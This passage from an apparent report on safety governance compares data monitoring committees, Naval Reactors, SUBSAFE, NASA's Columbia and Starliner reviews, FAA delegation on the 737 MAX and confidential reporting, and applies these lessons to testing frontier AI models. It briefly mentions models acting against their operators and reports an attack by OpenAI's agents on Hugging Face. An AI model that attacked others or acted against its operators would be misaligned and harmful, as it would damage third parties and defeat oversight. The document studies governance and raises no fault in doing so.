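Most of the evidence that committees change decisions comes from individual trials such as ILLUMINATE. A comparison of trials with and without committees would be hard to interpret, because sponsors set up committees mainly for dangerous trials, which are more likely to stop early anyway. Committees also usually recommend continuing, and that recommendation looks the same whether they examined the data closely or barely looked.

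Published trial reports often omit the details readers need to judge whether a monitoring committee was independent or why a trial stopped early. Fernandes, van der Lee and Offringa (2009), in *A systematic review of the reporting of Data Monitoring Committees' roles*, searched eight medical journals for trials involving children published from 2005 to 2007. They found 648, of which 89 mentioned a monitoring committee, and only 33 of those stated whether its members were independent of industry. Among 32 trials that ended early, 22 did not report any stopping guidelines set in advance. Some may have had guidelines without reporting them, but readers could not tell whether those trials stopped under a rule or because someone liked the results.

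The case for committees therefore rests largely on how they work. They take an early judgment away from people with a stake in it and use criteria that nobody can adjust to suit the results. The lawsuit experiments described earlier support this approach. Registration doesn't involve a committee, but it offers more direct evidence that fixing criteria in advance changes what researchers report.

### What AI testing would need

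A monitoring committee needs an outcome that everyone accepts. Deaths are easy to count. For less clear outcomes, such as heart attacks, many trials use a separate panel that decides whether each case meets the definition without knowing which treatment the patient received. AI developers mostly measure how well a model does on questions or tasks. Experts can disagree about what score would show that a model could help someone make a weapon, and a committee without an agreed threshold would be in a similar position to VIGOR's committee.

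Developers can use a control group to study some AI risks. To study misuse, a developer could randomly assign volunteers to attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with or without the model's help. Designing a control group is much harder for the risk that a model will act against its operators once many people are using it.

Keeping the results from the sponsor is probably the hardest part to copy. Pfizer could not secretly repeat the ILLUMINATE trial to see how torcetrapib was performing, but an AI developer has the model and can rerun many tests itself, often within hours. Its engineers also need some of the results to fix the problems the tests reveal. Outsiders can test only what the developer lets them access.

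Parts of the arrangement could still be useful. An outside group could keep its test questions secret and tell the developer only whether the model had reached a pass mark they had both agreed beforehand. They would need to limit repeat attempts, because each retest, like each extra look at a trial's results, raises the chance of getting a favorable result by luck. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck, and attempts are independent, it has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A charter could fix the number of attempts in advance or raise the pass mark with each one.

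A developer that releases a model in stages could come closer to a clinical trial by agreeing with outsiders, before the first stage, on how many serious incidents would stop the release from going further. The outsiders would then count the incidents. This would work for frequent harms from which people can recover, but not for the 3% catastrophe in the earlier example, because the first incident the outsiders counted would be the catastrophe.

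## Naval Reactors and independent technical authority

In the US Navy, the engineers who know the nuclear reactors best make the safety decisions about them, while separate program managers are responsible for the ships' cost and schedule. These engineers form a technical authority, and nobody can depart from a safety requirement without their consent. This differs from a monitoring committee, which works partly by keeping results from the people with a stake in them.

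### An engineer in charge for eight years

Admiral Hyman Rickover set up the Naval Reactors program in 1948 to develop nuclear propulsion for warships, according to a later director's testimony reproduced on the history site NR-HA. The program belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. It controls every stage of a reactor's life, from research and design through crew training and maintenance to disposal. Ships' crews run the reactors day to day within limits that Naval Reactors sets.

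The director has unusual job security. Executive Order 12344 (Reagan Library, 1982) sets an eight-year term and requires the president to approve the appointment. The Columbia accident report, discussed below, calls eight years a minimum, but the Secretaries of the Navy and Energy can end the term early if both agree. The U.S. Code section *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) keeps the order in force until a law changes it, so a president cannot simply revoke it.

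A long term also means the director will probably still be in office when a bad decision comes to light. A naval officer who moves on after two or three years could leave the consequences to a successor.

The director has two chains of command. In the Navy, the director answers to the chief of naval operations. In the Department of Energy, under the U.S. Code's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors* section, the director reports to the Secretary of Energy through another official but is guaranteed direct access to the Secretary. An admiral who wants a reactor back in service early therefore cannot settle the matter by pressuring a single superior.

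Information also reaches the director by more than one route. Captains of nuclear ships write to the director personally, and Naval Reactors keeps its own representatives at shipyards and laboratories, so a local manager cannot easily hide a problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes several practices that support this. Contractors put technical recommendations in formal, peer-reviewed written reports rather than slides. The program insists on airing minority opinions, and if nobody disagrees with a proposal, managers must examine it critically themselves. The program also records the reason for every technical requirement, so an engineer who wants to relax one has to address that reason.

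By 2003, the Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Its nuclear-powered ships had travelled over 127 million miles.

This is an excellent record, but it rules out only fairly frequent accidents. If the true rate were one accident per 1,800 reactor-years, the Navy would still have had about a 5% chance of reaching 5,500 without one. In a fleet of 100 reactors, that rate would mean an accident about every 18 years. The record also depends on what the Navy counts as a reactor accident. The Navy does not count the loss of two nuclear submarines, the *Thresher* in 1963 and the *Scorpion* in 1968, because it does not blame the reactor for either.

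### SUBSAFE

The *Thresher* sank during a deep dive on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy thought the most likely cause was a failed pipe joint that let in seawater. The reactor then shut down, and the crew could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface. During the submarine's last shipyard stay, inspectors had used a new ultrasonic method to check 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints, on condition that the work did not delay the ship. About 14% of those joints were substandard, but no one checked the rest that way before the *Thresher* went to sea.

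Two months after the accident, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program for preventing flooding and recovering from it. SUBSAFE certifies only the parts that keep water out, such as the hull and the pipes and valves exposed to the sea, and the systems that bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. Until a submarine had its certificate, the Navy limited how deep it could go and how it could maneuver.

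The Navy certifies these parts using what it calls objective quality evidence, meaning records of measurements, tests and inspections that someone else can verify. It does not certify a weld without these records, even if the welder is sure it will hold.

A program manager who wants an exception to a requirement of SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, needs approval from both the body with final authority over technical requirements and the body that verifies compliance. Sullivan told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) that his engineering office at the Naval Sea Systems Command was the authority for the technical requirements. The Columbia investigators found that the Navy granted few exceptions and that SUBSAFE was relatively immune to budget pressure.

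SUBSAFE's assessments are deterministic, meaning staff check whether each part meets its requirement instead of estimating the probability that it will fail. This leaves less room for motivated reasoning, because an assessor can shade a probability downward without noticing but would find it much harder to persuade herself that a missing inspection record exists. The method is only as good as the requirements, so a submarine that meets all of them can still sink from a cause they don't cover.

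From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost only the *Scorpion*, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. SUBSAFE probably explains much of the decline, though submarine design and crew training also improved over the same period.

### What the Columbia investigators found at NASA

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and struck the wing. NASA had begun studying the Navy's methods before the accident. According to its *NNBE Progress Report* (2003), a joint team started work in August 2002, first on SUBSAFE and later on Naval Reactors.

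The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with both programs and found that the shuttle program controlled schedule, cost, safety, technical requirements and waivers (permissions to depart from a requirement), all of which the Navy kept separate. NASA's safety staff depended for most of their funding on the programs they checked, because each program decided how much safety work to buy. One safety official at the Johnson Space Center represented the center, the shuttle program and NASA headquarters at the same time, and was supposed to assess his own activities independently before each launch.

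Waivers had become routine. NASA had granted them for 3,233 of the 4,222 listed shuttle items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. More than 36% of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. A waiver was not necessarily careless, because NASA granted one whenever it could not redesign or replace a component. But when three quarters of these items have waivers, a new request is unlikely to alarm anybody.

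Schedule pressure came largely from the International Space Station, since NASA had committed to launching one of its main sections by a set date. The Board concluded that the emphasis on schedule, together with shrinking resources, gradually led managers and engineers to miss signs of danger. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and managers came to regard the strikes as a maintenance problem. After foam hit a booster rocket on an earlier flight, they approved the next launch. The chair of *Columbia*'s mission management team later called the reasoning behind that approval "lousy" in an email.

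While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers assessing damage from a foam strike asked for images of the wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to show that the damage was dangerous without images that could have helped them do so. The Board wrote that NASA had inverted the burden of proof, because in a dangerous operation the people who want to proceed should have to prove that it is safe. The foam was also about 400 times larger than the objects the engineers' computer model was designed for. The mission's managers heard only a three-minute version of the engineers' 40-minute briefing.

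The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. The outside assessor in the earlier example gives estimates that are either four times too high or four times too low. If a company wants to release only models with a risk below 1% and he reports 0.75%, the true risk could be 3% or about 0.2%, so nobody can prove from his report whether the model is safe. The table shows how often the company would release two models under each rule.

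| Rule | Model with a true risk of 3% | Model with a true risk of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Release unless the estimate proves the risk is above 1% | Half the time | Always |
| Release only if the estimate proves the risk is below 1% | Never | Half the time |

Requiring proof of safety stops the dangerous model every time but holds back the safer one half the time. It also gives a team eager to launch a reason to ask for better tests. If a launch can go ahead unless someone proves danger, the same team benefits from poor evidence, as the shuttle managers did when there were no images.

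The Board recommended an independent technical engineering authority for the shuttle. It would write the technical standards, have sole authority to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

Outsiders had been giving NASA similar advice for 17 years. After the shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the Rogers Commission called for an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but gave it no such authority and left much of the safety staff's funding with the programs. Congress's auditors criticized this arrangement in 1990, and a review team found in 1999 that the safety organization was still not independent enough.

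### Technical authority and the Starliner flight

NASA set up a technical authority after the *Columbia* accident. At first, NASA's chief engineer held it and delegated it to named specialists. In 2006, NASA moved to separate authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, delegated through the directors of its field centers. A program manager now needs the relevant authority's consent to depart from a technical requirement, and disputes can go up to NASA's administrator.

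The 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule strained the new arrangement. NASA had hired Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the space station as a service. Starliner launched on June 5, 2024 with two astronauts for a mission of eight to 14 days. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed and the capsule temporarily lost full control of its movement. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. After months of argument, NASA sent the capsule home empty in September, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

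NASA released its investigation in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that the investigators interviewed 66 people and found three root causes, all organizational: NASA's hands-off approach to the contract, poor systems engineering at Boeing, and a culture that accepted more risk to have two working providers. NASA acknowledged that it had let the goal of having two providers influence engineering and operational decisions.

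Several of the findings resemble those about *Columbia*. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed flights, and NASA accepted the risk of further trouble without resolving why they might overheat. In the five years before the crewed flight, the launch date kept slipping a little at a time, so the program spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch. Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026) quotes NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, on the "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" that followed more than 30 launch attempts. Once the capsule was in orbit, some staff felt they had to show it was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. One compared arguing against the optimists to "pushing a rock uphill".

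The investigators also found a design flaw in Starliner. NASA required the capsule to be able to leave orbit even after two failures in its propulsion system, but Starliner had never met this requirement, and nobody noticed until shortly before the crewed launch (SpaceQ, 2026). Technical authority is limited in such cases because it cannot refuse an exception that nobody knows to request. Naval Reactors would be more likely to catch such a flaw because it controls the design, whereas NASA was buying flights from a company that knew the capsule much better than NASA did. Aviation regulators face a related problem when they delegate certification to manufacturers.

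The Starliner flight illustrates why the Board had wanted the technical authority to decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA did not formally classify the flight as a mishap until 2026. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, NASA's outside safety advisers, argued that classifying it as one soon after docking would have made clear who had authority over the crew's return.

NASA still did better than in 2003. It tested thrusters on the ground and eventually chose the safer way home, while the managers of *Columbia*'s flight never seriously looked for one. It also had more time, because the astronauts were safe aboard the station and another company's capsule could collect them. Its earlier decision to launch a crew on a vehicle with a known and unexplained fault was weaker.

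NASA's summary of the panel's 2025 report still lists technical authority among the factors behind the agency's biggest challenges. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* describes the panel's concern that budget cuts will shrink NASA's staff to its smallest since 1960 while service contracts blur responsibility for safety. A technical authority that loses its experts may still have a veto but lack the knowledge to decide when to use it.

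### How far the Navy's example carries

Naval Reactors is independent of the schedule and budget of the ships, but unlike an outside auditor, it designs the reactors it judges, and its engineers' reputations depend on those reactors being good. This arrangement would violate the strict version of the three lines of defence, which keeps the people who check a risk away from the work that creates it. The example therefore supports removing expert judges' stake in schedule and budget, but it offers little evidence on whether outsiders judge better.

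An engineer who designed a reactor could still be slow to see its faults. The program offsets this partly by keeping the same people responsible for the reactor for decades, so they would have to deal with any fault they missed. An AI team that moves on to the next model within months has much less reason to worry about the previous one.

The Board also chose its comparisons because they had succeeded. It did not look for organizations that had failed despite having a strong technical authority, so it could not tell how often the arrangement works. No one can separate the effect of the director's long term from that of the training, the written reports or the careful selection of staff, because Naval Reactors has had all of them together. Familiarity may also have influenced the choice of model. A history site's entry on the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) report lists six people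 from the naval nuclear program who worked for the Board, including its executive secretary, who had spent 33 years at Naval Reactors headquarters.

Conditions at Naval Reactors are also unusually favorable. It has worked for decades on variations of one kind of reactor, and its only customer, the Navy, cannot buy from anyone else and has to wait if Naval Reactors delays a submarine. A frontier AI developer that delays a model may lose customers to a rival within weeks. Bowman, the director who testified in 2003, said he was not qualified to suggest changes for NASA, though he thought Congress might draw useful conclusions from his account.

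Defenders of the comparison can fairly reply that the technology was not stable when Rickover started, since nobody had put a reactor in a submarine, and that the program kept its strict habits through those years. The program also had a rival in the Soviet navy, which built similar reactors under similar pressure and had several serious reactor accidents. The two navies differed in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that the American record was not due to easy technology.

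SUBSAFE is a second case, and its record can be compared with a worse one from before the change. The Board's third example, the Aerospace Corporation, is closer to an outside assessor. It is a nonprofit that independently verifies rockets for the US Air Force, builds none of them and faces no schedule or cost pressure. It had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories. The Board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches the corporation had worked on, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The rockets and payloads may also have differed, so the gap probably overstates the corporation's contribution, but it suggests that a verifier with enough engineers and access need not be the builder.

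A defender of the Naval Reactors model can also argue that NASA's later troubles came from adopting only part of it. This has some merit, since the Starliner contract left NASA's engineers without the knowledge that Naval Reactors has. But the argument becomes hard to test if every failure counts as incomplete adoption.

An AI developer could copy the separation of duties more easily than the expertise. It could put one group in charge of the required safety tests, keep that group's budget and promotions outside the product teams' control, and require its consent for any exception. Writing the requirements is harder. Engineers know how strong a weld must be at a given depth, but nobody yet knows which test results would establish that a frontier model is safe, so good records would prove only that staff had run the tests properly. Still, no matter who can halt a release, a SUBSAFE-style rule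 would block a launch over a missing result as well as a bad one, so a team would gain nothing by skipping the test most likely to cause a delay.

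## Aviation: delegated certification, accident investigation and confidential reporting

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on the expertise of the companies it oversees, as NASA did with Starliner. The FAA must certify an aircraft's design before the manufacturer can sell the aircraft in the United States, but the manufacturer's own employees do most of the checking on the FAA's behalf.

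### Why manufacturers check their own aircraft

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years. Under a program it created in 2005, a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees who act for the FAA. An engineer in the unit, still paid by the manufacturer, might review a brake test and decide whether the brakes meet the rules, which an FAA engineer would otherwise have done.

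The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that the FAA delegates some certification work to manufacturers because it has limited staff and a manufacturer's engineers know the product best. Regulators in other countries delegate too. The FAA intended to delegate the certification of familiar, low-risk designs and keep its own staff for new or safety-critical ones.

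In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft under authority delegated by the FAA. On the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

Delegated employees have better access to the design than almost any outsider could get, but they depend on the manufacturer for their pay and careers.

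### The 737 MAX and the four-second assumption

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some situations. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down unnecessarily, and the pilots would have to recognize the problem and counteract it.

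FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. FAA rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a design that relied on one sensor was acceptable only if pilots could be expected to respond to a sensor failure in time to prevent a catastrophe.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that four of Boeing's delegated employees knew about this evidence, and found no sign that any of them told the FAA. No rule required them to. If each had independently had a 50% chance of speaking up, all four would have stayed silent only about 6% of the time, so they probably shared a reason. The simplest one is the lack of any duty to report.

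The FAA missed other information as well.

| Date | Inside Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new could mean more certification work and pilot training. A delegated employee agrees | The committee has no evidence that this employee told the FAA |
| March 2016 | Managers approve a more powerful version of MCAS | Hours later, the FAA agrees to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed learn of the redesign only after the first crash |
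| June 2016 | After a test flight, a delegated employee raises concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data. Colleagues discount them | The employee does not pass the concerns on |

Faulty sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on both flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. The crashes led to the shareholder lawsuit against Boeing's board.

The 2013 plan was a deliberate choice about what to tell the regulator. Motivated reasoning seems more likely in an exchange from June 2016, when a Boeing engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the aircraft badly out of trim, which is very similar to what happened in both crashes.

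The program's chief engineer, who approved the more powerful MCAS, told the committee that he hadn't known it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. After the first flight in 2016, Boeing gave him restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of the delegated employees who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey could not measure how often pressure changed a finding, but someone who fears reporting pressure may also hesitate to report a design problem.

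Some of the pressure would have remained even if the FAA had taken the work back. The committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, for example over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff in 2020, 43% thought the agency delegated too much, and 49% believed it would not address safety concerns. Shepardson's Reuters report on the survey quoted an employee who said that meeting Boeing felt like bringing "Nerf weapons" to a knife fight.

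The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that Republicans on the committee called it "partisan". This is a reason to be cautious about the report's harsher judgments of motive, but the central facts are more secure because they come mostly from Boeing's own emails, test records and survey.

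### What changed after 2020

Two official reviews recommended stronger oversight and better communication between the FAA and delegated employees (Office of Senator Cantwell, 2020). In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and allows fines for supervisors who interfere with delegated employees. The FAA must approve each person a manufacturer selects for delegated work. It must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates certain findings on critical systems.

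The disclosure rule fills the gap that let the 2012 test go unreported. It probably helps most with clear facts, such as a bad test result, because an employee who has convinced herself that a problem is unimportant may not consider it safety-critical.

Early reviews found that the pressure continued. The Daily Herald's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* reports that in an FAA survey from May to July 2021, 35% of Boeing employees cited conflicts of interest and a lack of independence. In August 2021, the FAA's acting head of Boeing oversight wrote that the company's structure provided "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence", according to Stars and Stripes (2021). A whistleblower report from the Senate Commerce Committee found that the FAA was still investigating undue pressure on delegated staff.

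On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, but nobody died. Factory workers had removed the panel and put it back without its bolts, and Boeing had no record of the removal. The accident drew new attention to whether Boeing had changed, though it did not directly test the new certification rules because it was a manufacturing failure.

An expert panel required by the 2020 law reported the following month. According to The Air Current, the panel credited Boeing with reorganizing how it manages delegated employees, which left fewer opportunities for interference. But the panel found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the ranking that decides who loses work first. Employees across the company also doubted that its safety initiatives would last. Boeing had told staff to "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the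 panel saw little or no attention to seeking or listening.

Later evidence is similarly mixed. In a Boeing-commissioned survey described in Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*, nearly a quarter of respondents feared retaliation for raising safety issues, though concerns seemed to be lessening. That share is a little lower than the 29% in 2016, but the two surveys may have asked different questions. In May 2024, Boeing surveyed about 2,100 workers. Gulf News' *May survey results were released in a memo ahead of a hearing* reports that fewer than half of frontline manufacturing staff said schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards.

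In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague with delegated FAA authority to approve a 737 MAX to meet a delivery schedule, although the colleague had found that the aircraft did not comply with the rules. The colleague's finding suggests that delegated staff can reach conclusions their employer does not want. The 2020 law may have made such pressure easier to punish, but it did not prevent the pressure in this case.

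### Investigators who do not regulate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American air accidents. In 1975, Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. The NTSB determines an accident's probable cause and recommends changes. It cannot write safety rules or fine an airline, and it has no duty to promote flying, which was part of the FAA's legal mandate until 1996.

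The separation matters because the regulator's own mistake may have caused the accident, in which case an FAA investigator would have to fault colleagues. In January 2013, a lithium battery caught fire on a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. The NTSB concluded, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the most severe effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had failed to notice the omission.

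In December 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA had already told airlines to remind pilots how to respond to the malfunction, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came three months later. The FAA may have honestly believed that the reminder was enough, but grounding the MAX would also have meant questioning its own certification of the aircraft. In September 2019, the NTSB issued recommendations on the assumptions manufacturers make in safety assessments about how pilots will react.

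The NTSB's independence has limits. It relies partly on technical help from the manufacturers and airlines that take part in its investigations, and the FAA can decline its recommendations. It also does most of its work after people have died or nearly died.

### The path of a confidential report

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

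The FAA started its own reporting program in May 1975, but pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognized that its enforcement role would discourage trust in the program. It asked NASA to run it instead, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA helps pay for it, but NASA receives the reports and has no power to punish anyone.

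Suppose a pilot misreads a clearance and descends too early, but nothing happens. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what follows if she reports it:

1. She submits a form online or by post. The top strip carries her name and contact details.
2. Two analysts, who are usually experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen the report within five working days. If it describes a continuing hazard, they can send an alert, without her name, to whoever is able to fix it.
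3. If they select the report for fuller analysis, an analyst may phone her to clarify the details.
4. NASA returns the strip to her as proof that she filed and removes identifying details from its records.
5. The analysts code the report and combine it with any others about the same event. The anonymous version goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

The FAA may still learn about her descent from another source, such as radar. It can then record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her license if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. She must also have filed her report within ten days, and the FAA must not have found her in violation in the previous five years. The immunity is therefore limited to honest mistakes, and it gives her a personal reason to report quickly.

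The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026, it had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Most alerts concern modest problems. In 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway after a warning about confusing markings.

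NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, and it does not analyze every report in depth. Some years ago, the program's director told InvestigateWest that funding had been flat since 1997 and that staff fully processed only 20% of reports.

The reports also come mainly from people who operate aircraft. Of the 8,846 that NASA received in February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 and mechanics filed 260. NASA's monthly count has no separate category for engineers at manufacturers, the people who had doubts about MCAS.

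### How much of aviation's safety record to credit

In 2018, the FAA said that deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights had fallen by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death. Independent investigation and confidential reporting may have contributed to this record, but the statistics don't measure how much either did.

The reforms took effect in 1975 and 1976, more than 20 years before the period the FAA measured. Their effects may have built up slowly, as investigators and analysts found one hazard after another. But engines, cockpit warning systems and pilot training also improved, and no comparable group of American airlines operated without the reforms. Delegation expanded during the same period, so a manufacturer could cite the same safety record to defend delegation. The figures also leave out the 737 MAX crashes, which happened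 abroad to foreign airlines flying an aircraft the FAA had certified.

The number of reports is a poor measure of safety, because a rise could come from more danger, more flights, a simpler reporting form or greater trust in the system. The FAA warns that many incidents go unreported and that some people may file reports to minimize their own blame. NASA credits the system with contributing to several changes, including the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical phases of flight, but says the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

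Individual cases are better evidence that the idea is sound. The warning from the near miss before TWA 514 never reached the crew who needed it. The day before the first 737 MAX crash, MCAS activated wrongly on the same aircraft. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit saved the flight by working out that the crew should cut power to the stabilizer. The captain logged some of the warnings but not the use of the cutoff switches, so the next crew did not know about the remedy. ASRS would have been too slow to help them, since its analysts can take five working days to screen a report. Confidential reporting is better suited to patterns that recur over weeks or months.

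### Reporting channels at AI developers

Staff at AI developers may also notice dangers that never appear in a formal assessment. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some of them legal protection. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for telling the authorities that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Covered employees must also have an anonymous internal channel for such concerns, with monthly updates on the investigation. Illinois's SB 315 contains similar provisions.

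The law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover an engineer on a product team who comes across a problem.

ASRS responds mainly to pilots' fear that the regulator will punish them for their own mistakes. AI researchers fear instead that their employer will punish them for exposing the company's mistakes, and SB 53 protects them from that retaliation. But it provides no equivalent of NASA, which receives ASRS reports and does not regulate pilots. The authorities that receive a researcher's report may be able to take action against her employer, so she cannot quietly flag a small problem without risking a legal dispute.

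The threshold for protection is also much higher for AI researchers than under ASRS, which accepts any incident that someone thinks worth reporting. The Boeing employee who raised doubts about a test flight in June 2016 was told by his colleagues that they were unfounded. An AI researcher with similar doubts about a rushed evaluation could not easily say that they amounted to a specific and substantial danger. A lower threshold would also help counter motivated reasoning, because people could describe what happened without first having to conclude that it was dangerous.

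The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, scored developers' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. It used public documents and companies' survey answers, with evidence up to June 3, 2026. The table shows five of the nine companies; the other four averaged 0.5 or less.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
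| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation process | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The leading companies do fairly well on explaining how to report and much worse on handling a report afterward. All nine scored zero for monitoring for retaliation in the year after an investigation, and zero for measuring outcomes such as how long investigations take or whether the people who reported were satisfied. A zero can mean that a company disclosed nothing, so some may do more than they disclose. But outsiders cannot tell whether anyone uses the reporting channels or whether a report has ever changed a release decision.

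The Future of Life Institute found no publicly reported whistleblower or retaliation incidents at Anthropic since the summer 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. This could mean staff have little to report, managers resolve concerns internally, or people keep quiet. The disputes it lists at other companies mostly concern workplace conduct, military contracts or product policy. At Meta, an arbitration ruling bars a former director from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The ruling has little to do with catastrophic risk, but it could discourage staff from speaking publicly about other problems. Better evidence may come from California's attorney general, who must publish anonymized summaries of employees' reports every year from 2027.

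An AI version of ASRS would also have trouble protecting reporters' identities. Removing a pilot's name from a report leaves many thousands of possible authors, but perhaps a dozen people worked on a particular model's dangerous-capability tests, and their managers could guess who wrote a detailed report. An outside body could reduce this risk by pooling reports from several developers and publishing only general patterns, although urgent warnings would still have to name the model.

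AI also has no equivalent of the NTSB. The nonprofit METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, but it has no legal power to demand evidence from a developer.

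## Pre-mortems, appointed dissenters and red teams

A reporting channel helps only when an employee already has a doubt and decides to share it. A company can also make finding fault part of people's work by holding pre-mortems, setting up red teams, or appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's preferred option regardless of their own view.

These methods push people to examine reassuring evidence as hard as they would examine alarming evidence. They cost little, and a company can adopt them without changing anyone's pay or giving up control of the decision. Because pay and control stay the same, managers can easily ignore the results.

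### How a pre-mortem works

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the pre-mortem for project teams. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, gives these steps:

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone writes down alone every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they would normally think it impolitic to mention.
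4. Each person in turn, starting with the project manager, reads out one reason, until the group has recorded them all.
5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

In an ordinary review, the leader asks what might go wrong, and a tactful colleague can play down the risks. In a pre-mortem, the team assumes the project has failed, so someone who names a serious flaw is doing what the leader asked. Klein describes a pre-mortem for a project to supply algorithms to military planners. A man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. Members of the team knew about both the problem and the solution, but needed an occasion to raise them.

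In a pre-mortem at an AI developer, the leader might ask the team to imagine that, a year after launch, the model has caused the catastrophe the assessor gave a 0.6% chance, and to explain how the assessment went wrong. Someone might write that the team dropped a test to save time, or that the people who tried to misuse the model were less skilled than real attackers. The last step is the weak point, because the project manager, who usually wants the launch, decides what to do with the list of reasons. Sending the list to the risk officer and the board as well would help.

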